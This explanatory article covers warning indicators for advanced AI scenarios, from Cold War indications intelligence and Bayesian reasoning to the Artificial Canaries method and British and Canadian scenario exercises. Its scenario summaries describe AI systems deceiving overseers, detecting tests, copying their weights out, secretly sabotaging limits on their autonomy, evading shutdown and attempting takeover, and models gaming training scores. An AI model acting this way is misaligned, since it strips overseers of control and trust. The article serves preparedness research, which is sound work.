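# Indicator sets that tie observable signs to advanced AI scenarios, proposed for government watch

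## How a warning list for an AI scenario works

A warning list is a set of observable signs, chosen in advance, that would be more likely to appear if a particular scenario had begun. Intelligence agencies have used such lists since the late 1940s to watch for preparations for war. Researchers, think tanks and some government bodies have recently proposed similar lists for advanced artificial intelligence, so that a government could tell which of several scenarios was unfolding while it still had time to act. Most of the AI lists are think-tank drafts rather than working government systems.

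Each list starts from a scenario, which is a description of a plausible course of events that planners prepare for without predicting it. Four scenarios recur. In a sudden capability jump, AI systems gain abilities within weeks or months that were years away on the earlier trend. In AI R&D automation, AI systems take over most AI research and engineering, which could make each generation of systems arrive faster than the one before. In a loss of control, people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. In a state sprint, a government concentrates money, talent and hardware on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals. Definitions of AGI vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically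 valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The scenarios can overlap, since automated research might cause a capability jump.

Compute is the computing hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models and follow progress. It stops being informative once the best models score near the top. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For example, a system with a four-hour time horizon at 50% success completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the system itself runs, and it is shorter at an 80% success rate.

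### Where the lists come from

In 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, British analysts drew up a checklist for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and passed it to American officials, who expanded the idea into 112 indicators. The British then cut that version to 81, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of *The Next War*. North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught the American agencies largely by surprise, and within weeks an interagency Watch Committee was meeting to review the signs. The committee lasted 25 years, according to *Warning Intelligence* by Grabo, who spent three decades as a warning analyst. Its support staff later worked from a list of 123 types of action, including a major move of long-range bombers to forward bases and the cancellation of Soviet scientists' visits abroad. The approach has since spread to cyberattacks.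 A framework from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US professional body, breaks an expected attack into indicators that defenders can monitor continuously, according to MeriTalk's *INSA Releases Framework for Better Cyber Threat Sharing*.

Warning analysis distinguishes indicators from indications. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a 1959 article in the CIA's journal, defines an indicator as a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for war, and an indication as evidence that they are taking it or have taken it. In an example from Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology*, "Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels" was one of the 123 indicators on the list, and a Soviet Tu-95 bomber's flight over the US carrier *Constellation* was an indication. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adopt the same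 distinction for their AI list in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. A model copying itself to an outside server without permission can be an indicator on a list for years without a single indication being recorded, so a long list of indicators is not evidence that anything has happened.

### Building a list

Building a warning list starts with defining the scenario, and a vague definition weakens every later step. Ramsey and Boerner learned this when they asked five people experienced in warning work to judge how strongly each of 28 war indicators pointed to each of seven kinds of hostile action, from surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Some of the disagreements were deep, but others were only about what the names of the seven actions meant, and much of the discrepancy went away once the judges had cleared that up. Ramsey and Boerner then rewrote the descriptions around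 seven components, including the attacker, the area, the forces used and the targets. AI scenarios need similar care. "AI automates AI research" could mean that models write most of a company's code, or that they choose and run the experiments without people, and the signs would differ.

The drafters next list the steps the scenario would need. At this stage, Patton asked which steps are essential, which show a commitment that only a decision to fight would produce, and how precautions taken in a crisis differ from preparations for an attack. A short list for automated AI research might be as follows. AI agents become able to design and run experiments. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) gives those agents a large share of its compute. Its staff shift from doing experiments to checking them, and its models improve faster.

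Every step then needs an observable sign, which is often more ordinary than the step itself. Patton wanted a separate list for each kind of source, including one for what American embassy staff in Moscow might notice on an ordinary day. Closed subway stations, or fire engines missing from their usual places, could support a suspicion that late civil defence preparations had begun. He planned another list for rail travellers, limited to what they could see from a train window. In the AI example, the developer's internal usage records would show the agents' share of compute, job advertisements and surveys of researchers would show the change in staff work, and benchmark scores and the gaps between releases would show the faster improvement.

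The kind of trace a development leaves largely determines who could collect it. Anyone can read published benchmark scores, but usage records require developer access, meaning information or testing rights that only the company building a model can grant. An entry that nobody can observe adds nothing useful to the list. Patton admitted a similar gap for Soviet missiles. His colleagues had failed to write a satisfactory list and expected to manage it only after more experience with American missiles.

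The next part of a warning list is a trigger, an indicator value agreed in advance that prompts a review or a response. Some writers call it a "tripwire". Sarma and colleagues give the example of AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research, which would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their slower forecasts. One reason to fix the value early is Grabo's observation that people readily accept evidence for the view they already hold, and that an analyst who has put an opinion in print is extremely reluctant to change it. Cold War officials nonetheless distrusted automatic triggers. State Department staff feared that formal lists would lead to "a mechanical handling of the watching process", and Patton was wary of proposals for a machine that would give a "temperature" reading, because its inputs would be uncertain and their weighting even more so. A trigger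 that prompts a review and leaves the conclusion to people avoids much of this difficulty.

The last step is to report the warning to someone who can act on it. Patton described a progression from a general warning, which might convey only unease, through a contingent one (if certain further things happen, war may be imminent), to an unconditional one. Many later schemes use warning levels for the same purpose, with each level on the scale summing up many indications. The Watch Committee met on Wednesdays and issued its printed report on Fridays, though in a crisis a conclusion could reach the White House in under an hour. Grabo did not think fast delivery was enough. She wrote that the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the people warning him enough to act.

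### Diagnostic value

A sign that always accompanies a scenario is still poor evidence for it if the sign is just as likely under other scenarios. Training material for analysts from Pherson Associates (2012) defines an indicator as a set of observable conditions that would be very unlikely to occur together without the event in question. An indicator's diagnostic value is how much more likely it is under one scenario than under the others.

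The arithmetic is a form of Bayes' theorem, which Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, set out for CIA readers in 1972:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if the scenario is under way, divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, so the ratio is 2 and seeing them deploy doubles the estimated odds of war.

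Suppose a government starts by giving an AI scenario a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Sign A appears 60% of the time when the scenario is under way and 20% of the time otherwise, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 3 to 19, which is a chance of about 14%. Sign B appears 90% of the time when the scenario is under way and 80% of the time otherwise, so seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the chance from 5% to a little under 6%.

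| | Appears in the 50 real cases | Appears in the other 950 | Chance of the scenario if the sign appears | Chance if it does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A | 30 | 190 | 13.6% | 2.6% |
| Sign B | 45 | 760 | 5.6% | 2.6% |

Seeing Sign B barely changes the odds, but the last column shows that its absence halves them, just as the absence of Sign A does. That is a reason to record what has not happened, and Patton's colleagues kept summaries of negative as well as positive indications.

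The percentages used in the calculation are judgments. Critics told Zlotnick that analysts would never agree on exact figures. The reply was that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but less visibly. The starting figure matters too. If it were 1% instead of 5%, Sign A would raise the chance only to about 3%.

How much a sign tells us depends on which alternative we compare the scenario with. Zlotnick described a big power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By that point the threats and alerts have already ruled out a quiet outcome, and the main alternative to invasion is heavy pressure that stops just short of it. Troops would move in either case, so the ratio of the two likelihoods falls to about 1, and the movement doesn't help to distinguish invasion from pressure when people most want it to. Similarly, a rising time horizon is good evidence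 against stagnation in AI but may be poor evidence for choosing between a sudden jump and fast but steady growth. Ramsey and Boerner found the same problem in their scores, which ran from −2 (strong evidence against) to +2 (strong evidence for). Limited war and guerrilla war had nearly the same profile across the eight indicators they analysed in full, so those indicators could do little to separate them.

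Multiplying ratios also assumes that each sign adds independent evidence. Suppose Sign A is a record score on one coding benchmark and Sign C, which also has a ratio of 3, is a record on another. If the two were independent, seeing both would take the odds to 9 to 19, a chance of 32%. But if one new model set both records and the benchmarks contain much the same tasks, anyone who has seen Sign A should expect Sign C whether or not the scenario is under way. Sign C's ratio, *given Sign A*, is then close to 1, and the chance stays near 14%. With partial overlap, where Sign C follows Sign A 80% of the time under the scenario and 60% otherwise, the chance is about 17%. Grabo called a related hazard "false confirmation", in which the same information arrives from sources that look independent but share an origin. Ten news stories based on one company announcement are a common example. Ramsey and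 Boerner addressed the problem by defining clusters of related indicators and treating each cluster together.

### Timing and error

A leading indicator appears before a development, and a trailing indicator appears after it. Sarma and colleagues regard the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Job losses are a trailing indicator of capability because firms have to adopt a system before it can displace workers.

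Early signs tend to be ambiguous. Patton sorted war indicators into long-range, medium-range, short-range and immediate stages. Long-range actions, such as building up a military capability, left the most time to respond but did not necessarily commit the enemy to war. Late actions were urgent and costly enough to suggest commitment, but left little time. Lead times can also shrink. A 1954 US intelligence estimate put the warning before a full-scale Soviet attack that followed mobilization at 30 days to six months, but projected that by 1957 there might be only hours, or no specific warning beyond radar. Evidence also weakens with age. In the summer of 1962 the Soviets gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but Zlotnick noted that these could not bind Moscow indefinitely. Similarly, a developer's statement in January that its agents do not run their own experiments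 is weaker evidence by June.

Any trigger can fail by firing when the scenario is not under way (a false alarm) or by not firing when it is (a missed warning). With Sign A alone as the trigger, the 1,000 cases yield 30 correct alarms, 20 misses and 190 false alarms. Requiring both Sign A and an independent sign of equal strength cuts the false alarms to 38 but raises the misses to 32.

Which mixture of errors is better depends on how much harm each kind does. Grabo argued that even an estimated 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have prompted action to disperse the fleet. But she opposed always reporting the worst case, because a service that did so would lose all credibility. Her example of this damage is an imperfect fit, because the warnings in it were valid when issued. They came to look false because Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on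 Western Europe, often at the last minute. The French and Dutch then failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940.

A government's own actions cause some false alarms. CIA officials pointed out in 1954 that watchers who did not know what American and allied forces were doing would misread the Soviet response, and the National Security Council agreed to keep the Watch Committee informed of significant US actions. A rival that buys up chips just after new export controls may be starting a sprint or only reacting to the controls.

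Patton's practice suggests that one way to manage both errors is to begin with a response that takes little effort. When a single major indicator appeared, his colleagues alerted collectors in the field to look for the others that should accompany it, even if nobody yet believed war was near.

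## Early proposals, 2021 to 2024: canary milestones and federal emergency scenarios

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Whittlestone, academics at Oxford and Cambridge, set out what they believed to be the first detailed method for finding early warning signs of major AI progress. They offered it as a prototype for others to test. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners took underground to detect bad air. Surveys at the time asked experts when AI would match people at every task, but the answers varied widely and did not show why the experts disagreed or what would change their minds. Other projects tracked AI progress in detail but did not systematically try to identify which measurements mattered most.

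### How the canaries method works

The method starts with a particular event, such as the arrival of AI that performs like an average adult. Researchers then interview people with relevant knowledge. Cremer and Whittlestone advised against asking machine learning researchers directly for the steps to human-level AI, because that question lies outside their expertise. But machine learning researchers can describe what their everyday methods fail to do, and psychologists can describe the human abilities they find missing in machines. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. A survey of a larger group can check which milestones are widely accepted.

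Next, the experts draw a causal graph. Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow further progress on B. A group can give the arrows a stricter meaning, for instance that B is impossible without A. The experts may draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or build one graph together and vote where they disagree.

The canaries are the milestones on which much of the graph depends. Some have many arrows leading out of them, so reaching one would open the way to many other abilities. Others are bottlenecks that must be reached before an important later milestone. Experts have to decide how many arrows make a milestone a canary. Cremer and Whittlestone preferred a low threshold because they thought it better to watch a few false canaries than to miss a real one.

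A bottleneck milestone is more informative when it is missed than when it is reached. Suppose a government gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and believes this can happen only if a certain milestone is reached this year. Suppose also that the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached this year even if human-level AI will not arrive within five years. If the milestone is missed, the chance of human-level AI within five years drops to zero. If it is reached, the odds only double, from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a chance of about 18%.

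### The map of human-level AI

Cremer and Whittlestone gave two illustrations, the first of which was voter manipulation. They supposed that the clumsy conversation of automated social media accounts was holding manipulators back, and suggested sentiment analysis, software that detects the attitude in a text, as a possible canary. The second, which they worked out more fully, was AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require.

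The milestones for human-level AI came from interviews that Cremer had conducted in 2019 and early 2020 with 25 experts in computer science, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Their complaints about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, gave 34 milestones. The two authors then drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion that their method called for, and described the result as "far from definitive". They picked out three candidate canaries:

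- Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. A system with these could break what it observes into separate parts and attach symbols to them, so that it could reuse the parts elsewhere. The authors expected this ability to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for use in new settings.
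- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions. On the map it depends on concept formation and leads to causal reasoning.

They explained the arrows around flexible memory in the most detail. A system cannot store everything it perceives in raw form, so it first needs compact representations. With flexible memory, it could revise an old interpretation when new information came in and keep learning from a changing stream of data. It could also act where rewards come long after the actions that earned them, because it could recall what it had done.

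The table compares some of the 34 milestones with the AI systems of late 2026.

| Milestone | What it requires | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Building and analysing correct sentences | Yes |
| Reading comprehension | Following themes and characters through long texts | Yes |
| Visual question answering | Answering open-ended questions about an image | Yes, for most ordinary images |
| Mathematical reasoning | Finding and developing proofs | Yes; AI systems have proved results that had been open for decades |
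| Theorising and hypothesising | Proposing theories and testable hypotheses | Partly; agents propose and run experiments but are less reliable on open-ended research |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge and reusing it in new settings | Partly; models search notes and long documents but retain little of them in the network itself |
| Continual learning | Learning continuously from new data | Mostly not; developers still teach models mainly in separate training runs |
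| Metric identification | Choosing measures of success that cannot be met in unintended ways | No; models still exploit flaws in the scores used to train them |
| Variable binding | Attaching symbols to learned representations | No agreed test |
| Conscious perception | Experiencing the world from a first-person perspective | No agreed test |

### Why the map aged

The clear passes in the table had much the same cause. Developers trained large language models on more text with more compute, and later rewarded them for correct answers to hard problems. Abilities shown as separate milestones on the map improved together.

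This weakens the map as a source of warning. Its arrows place variable binding before grammar and mathematical reasoning, but chatbots have written fluent, grammatical prose for years, and researchers still disagree about how far language models represent the world through variable binding. Because nobody can say when variable binding arrived, a government watching for this canary would have noticed its supposed consequences first.

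Part of the problem was that the experts were asked about the limits of current methods, so their answers became outdated as quickly as the methods did. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, after the interviews and before the paper, and it made much of the earlier evidence about language look old. Some of the experts also leaned toward the view that nothing essential was missing, and thought that reasoning and planning might emerge from larger models. That view could not become a milestone in a list of limitations. The nearest entry is "scalability", the ability to cope with new features without disproportionately more data and computing power. Developers largely got around that limitation by paying for the extra data and computing power.

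The arrows were also a weakness. Cremer and Whittlestone reasoned that abilities come in sequence in engineering and in cognitive development, citing the idea that a musical protolanguage prepared early humans for grammar. But a model trained on all kinds of text can acquire several abilities in one training run, so the order in which animals developed them is a weak guide to the order in AI.

More precise milestones would solve only some of this. It is easy to tell when a system reaches a given score on a named benchmark, but that may happen within a year or two without much else changing. An abstract ability such as variable binding stays relevant for longer, but only because nobody can tell whether a system has it. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that several of their milestones might be the same, and that narrower, nearer-term questions would give more reliable maps.

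Cremer and Whittlestone were also right about several limits of their map. They wrote that new research would add arrows and turn ordinary milestones into canaries, so a map would need revising, and that the only way to measure its accuracy was to use it and track its predictions. They recognised that the arrows carried no dates and that reaching one canary might lead to very rapid progress on the next milestones. They defended mapping anyway because they expected the realistic alternative, individual scholars' guesses, to be wrong more often. This is still a fair argument for structured expert judgement, though not for trusting any particular map. When Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) republished *Artificial Canaries* as a book chapter, they kept the same three canaries and still left the testing to future work.

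### The case for government measurement

Later in 2021, Whittlestone made a different proposal with Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should measure AI continuously and do much of the work themselves, because convening experts whenever a problem arose was too slow. Doing the work themselves would also help governments fit the measurements to policy decisions, build technical skill and depend less on outsiders. The US standards agency NIST had set a precedent in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

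Whittlestone and Clark suggested getting early warning by watching who was using large amounts of compute. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's training resources to its performance, had given a rough idea of what future systems would be able to do. This advice has held up better than the milestone map. Compute is easier to count than abstract abilities and rises before they appear, but it does not show which abilities will appear.

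Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments studying how companies deploy AI to see only what an ordinary customer could see. They allowed that companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging security threats. Customer access is enough to find bias in a product on sale, but it would not reveal a powerful model that a company used only internally.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed a plan for pilot projects, to be worked out with policymakers. Without government action, they expected governments to fall further behind companies in knowledge, be surprised by new systems and legislate in a hurry. They also expected industry to fund measurement schemes that served its own interests.

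### Three emergencies for the US government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents three scenarios and considers what federal officials could detect in each. The paper is a set of recommendations by researchers at Georgetown University, the research group Convergence Analysis and elsewhere, not an official plan. Two of the scenarios center on a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer.

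| Scenario | What happens | What officials might detect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A company uses a new model to automate its own AI research until nobody can steer the process | Warnings from staff, test results, company reports, online discussion, unusual hardware purchases | The earliest signs are inside the company |
| Stolen weights | A foreign state, probably helped by an insider, steals a powerful model and runs it without proper safeguards | Communications showing that the state knows about the model and plans a theft | Detecting the theft afterwards is easier but much less useful |
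| Biological weapons | A company publishes a model's weights, and within months someone finds a cheap way around its safeguards | Company scientists' doubts, heard in interviews or through a hotline | Nobody can withdraw published weights |

The loss-of-control scenario begins at a leading AI company whose previous model had already made its AI research two to three times as fast. A new model makes that research about ten times as fast. The company is unsure of its safeguards but fears that a less careful rival will overtake it, so it uses the model for its AI research.

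The warning signs appear inside the company. Tests suggest that the model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it, tell when they are testing it, and find flaws in the software that contains it. The model also suggests improvements to its own containment, which seem to work but cannot be properly checked by the staff. The safety team asks for a slower pace or a pause, and the leadership refuses. Thousands of experiments follow, which fewer and fewer people understand. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists. By then it has won the executives' trust and obtained more compute, and it eventually attempts a takeover.

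Wasil and colleagues thought their particular takeover story was unlikely and used it only to test the government's readiness. They listed the assumptions behind their scenarios, including that automated research could speed up further research, that methods of control could lag behind capabilities, and that developers might be unable to determine an AI agent's goals. If all these assumptions proved false, some of the dangers would be considerably less likely. They argued that officials should prepare for a plausible threat without waiting for scientists to agree on its probability.

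The proposed measures concentrated on detecting the speed-up in research, because the last stages would leave little room to act. Officials could regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly. Government institutes could test models for skill in AI research, autonomy and hacking, but only if companies voluntarily gave them access to models in internal use. Companies had to report some information under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Worried employees could call a hotline, and analysts could follow public forums and hardware purchases.

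Outsiders could see only the forums and some hardware purchases. These are weak evidence that people are losing control of AI, because excited posts and large chip orders are just as likely when AI is progressing quickly but people remain in control.

The interviews are more promising, since Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to ask how much AI was speeding up a company's research. In their scenario, a company answering honestly would have reported a two- to threefold speed-up under the previous model, when there was still time to prepare. Once research is running ten times as fast, a month between interviews covers about ten months of progress at the old pace, and the whole crisis might happen before the next one. Wasil and colleagues recommended agreeing on "red-lines" or "triggers" in advance, but did not propose a value for the research speed-up.

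### The gaps, and what has followed

Wasil and colleagues found weaknesses at each stage between noticing a threat and acting on it. The 2023 order required developers to report the results of safety tests but did not require them to run any. If staff noticed an alarming ability during development, outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to inform, and a senior official might dismiss the report because they did not see why skill at AI research was a security matter. Even if the warning got through, officials had little planning to draw on, and the National Preparedness Report, the federal review of the country's readiness for emergencies, did not cover AI risks.

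Their proposals included an AI emergency preparedness office, regular drills, and inspectors based inside AI companies, modelled on those at nuclear plants. They wanted the government to halt work on the model, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway acceleration of AI research.

The scenario has held up better than the canary map. It depends less on the order in which AI gains abilities than on what people inside a company would know and whether they would pass it on. Some of its details are now familiar because leading developers use AI agents for part of their research and often find that models suspect they are being tested.

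The reporting channel has changed since then. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary 30-day window for government access before a model's release, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Early access would help with a dangerous product, but in the loss-of-control scenario the trouble starts while the company is using the model internally, possibly long before release.

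The government has shown that it can intervene, though by improvising. Spencer Fane reported that, in an episode involving Anthropic, it used export-control powers to take a commercially deployed model offline over a claim that someone had bypassed its safeguards, and customers had no warning. California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reports, but no federal plan covers what should happen when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, according to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*.

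Researchers have continued to study the emergency itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, deals only with loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found that the literature still dealt almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and proposed sorting incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For incidents where it would be impossible, Gruetzemacher argued that governments need to invest immediately in measures that restrict what an AI system could attack. A warning that came only after control was lost would be too late for these measures.

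## Scenario exercises for governments in Britain, Canada and the EU

Wasil and colleagues wrote about emergencies that might unfold within months. Other groups have written broader scenarios of how AI might change the economy, security and daily life by about 2030. Officials use these mainly for stress-testing, which means checking whether a policy would still work in each of several futures. This doesn't require knowing which future is arriving, and the best-developed British, Canadian and European scenario sets all lack indicators.

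The Government Office for Science published Britain's official set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to the workshops, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, and the outside advisers and reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The office wants every department to plan from the same scenarios, though it states that they are not government policy.

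### How experts built the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science did not publish *AI 2030 Scenarios* until April 2025, but the method dates from 2023, when the office quickly wrote a first set of scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. For the 2025 report, the office consulted more than 70 experts and began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict. It described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. It then compared every extreme with every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five that seemed most varied and informative. A group that wanted early warning might have voted instead for the scenarios in which a few months' notice would help most.

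For the 2026 edition the office rewrote the evidence and the stories, then tested them in expert workshops and peer review. It also made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because how widely people use AI is separate from its effect on employment. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
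| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI | Many companies and countries compete, and everyone can afford access |
| Security | AI often evades human control; malfunctions and misuse are severe and widespread | AI acts as intended and stays under control; malfunctions and misuse are rarer and milder |
| Adoption | Use is regular but uneven, and people give AI little autonomy | AI runs through the economy and daily life with wide autonomy |
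| Labour displacement | AI mostly assists workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over AI leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but countries agree on shared standards |

AI capability progress slows in two of the five scenarios (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues on trend in two (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy), and accelerates sharply in one (Take-Off).

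| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, a market correction comes in 2028. Limits on compute, data and current model designs slow AI progress after that, and most employers keep AI under close control. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but the world is more dangerous. Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, businesses turn to cheap open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and criminals use them for cyberattacks that run for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

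In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker can do by 2030. Earlier accidents have led developers and governments to work seriously on safety, people stay involved in most tasks, and unemployment remains stable. In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable, but two American companies hold nearly the whole market, British unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad.

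### Take-Off

In the Take-Off scenario, AI systems automate AI research, and each improvement speeds up the next. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They learn continuously and coordinate with one another too quickly and on too large a scale for people to oversee.

In one scenario, the leading American companies have joined a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. The US government gets them first, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI sector. Leading developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to protect their technology and partly to limit misuse.

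The leading system has also acquired goals that nobody intended. During training it learned to resist human control and seek influence, without its operators noticing. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each repair seems to work, and nobody can check the system's reasoning. Under pressure from the race with China, people dismiss the concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure. Meanwhile, it secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy.

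Economic growth returns to the levels of the post-war boom, yet unemployment rises above recession levels. Managers still sign off major decisions, but they almost always approve advice they struggle to understand. Governments fear that a rival with even a small lead could leave them defenceless against cyberattack, so they take more risks. The office's outlook to 2040 includes the possibility that such AI systems threaten human existence.

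In this story, the AI system hides what a government would most want to detect. Many of the more visible developments are poor evidence because they also occur in Transformation Economy. In both scenarios, entry-level recruitment collapses, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and large protests break out, so officials could infer little from rising unemployment about which of the two they were in. The partnership between the US government and the leading companies is a more useful sign, because in Transformation Economy the government influences the companies but leaves them in private hands.

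### Signs in the British report

Neither the main text nor the annexes link an indicator to any scenario. The office wrote that scenarios can "provide early warnings" and suggested that readers ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to "measure and monitor", but it left the answers to policy teams.

An annex comes closest to a watch list. It lists conditions that the scenarios with high adoption and heavy job losses depend on, including continued exponential growth in the total computing power of AI chips, continued gains in training efficiency, and AI that costs much less than a person doing the same job. The office recommended further modelling and tracking of these trends, but did not say what values should prompt action or who should do the tracking.

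The scores cannot serve as indicators by themselves. The office defined only the two ends of each scale, so readers have to judge what a 3 looks like. Its drafters seem to have had trouble with this, since they scored Slow Burn 3 for distribution in the narrative and 2 in an annex. The ends also change between editions. AI Disappoints, in the 2023 set, and Slow Burn both score 1 for capability, but AI is far more capable in Slow Burn. By late 2026 even the new lower end looked partly out of date, because it describes AI that cannot drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, and AI systems had already proved mathematical results that had been open for decades.

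The scenarios also give officials little to look for in 2026 or 2027. Progress slows only after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and the decisive abilities arrive from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The office focused on outcomes in 2030 because descriptions of particular models would soon become outdated, and this focus suits stress-testing.

### An illustration: turning a scale into an indicator

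The scale for distribution and model access runs from a world in which closed models far outperform open-weight ones to a world in which the two are about equal. One possible measure for this scale is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, though this example is an illustration and does not come from the British report. The Government Office for Science, citing the research group Epoch AI, put this gap at around three months. The gap widens to about 18 months in the Transformation Economy scenario and also widens in Take-Off, but narrows somewhat in the other three scenarios.

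A government could ask the AI Security Institute to measure the gap every quarter with a fixed set of tests. Two readings in a row above nine months would trigger a review.

Suppose that officials start by giving each scenario a 20% chance. Suppose also that the gap has an 80% chance of setting off the trigger in Transformation Economy and in Take-Off, and a 20% chance in each of the others. The overall chance of a trigger is then:

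(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.44

After a trigger, the chance of Take-Off rises from 20% to 0.16 ÷ 0.44, or about 36%. Transformation Economy also rises to about 36%, and each of the other three scenarios falls to about 9%. Officials would need another sign, such as a merger of the leading companies under government control, to tell Take-Off from Transformation Economy.

All of these probabilities are invented. The office declined to estimate how likely its scenarios were, and it expects the real future to combine elements of several, but the calculation assumes that exactly one is happening. That is a good reason to follow the six scales separately and use the five scenarios for discussion.

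The indicator could also mislead. Chinese developers might stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, which would widen the gap without any take-off. If a company kept its strongest model for internal use, outsiders would underestimate the gap. The same six-month lag also matters much more when AI is improving quickly.

### The Canadian workshop

The Canadian exercise was smaller and dealt with national security. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. The conclusions are Cass-Beggs and da Mota's own and do not commit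 the government.

They built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast capabilities grow (five paths), whether people can reliably control AI (yes or no), and how many developers are at the frontier (many, two or one). They chose five of the 30 combinations for the security problems each would expose, and favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks.

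- **AI Stall:** AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, but it is more reliable and people use it much more widely, including for crime and attacks.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI. Experts cannot agree on whether progress is about to level off or take off.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or states each control an ASI.
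- **Hyperpower:** A single company or state controls the only ASI.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control the ASI, and its goals conflict with human survival.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out a scenario in which AI stays at AGI level, because they expected that stage to be brief. Developers could run many copies of an AGI at high speed, and those copies would soon produce something far more capable. The omission is unfortunate because the short period between AGI and ASI may be the last in which a warning could help.

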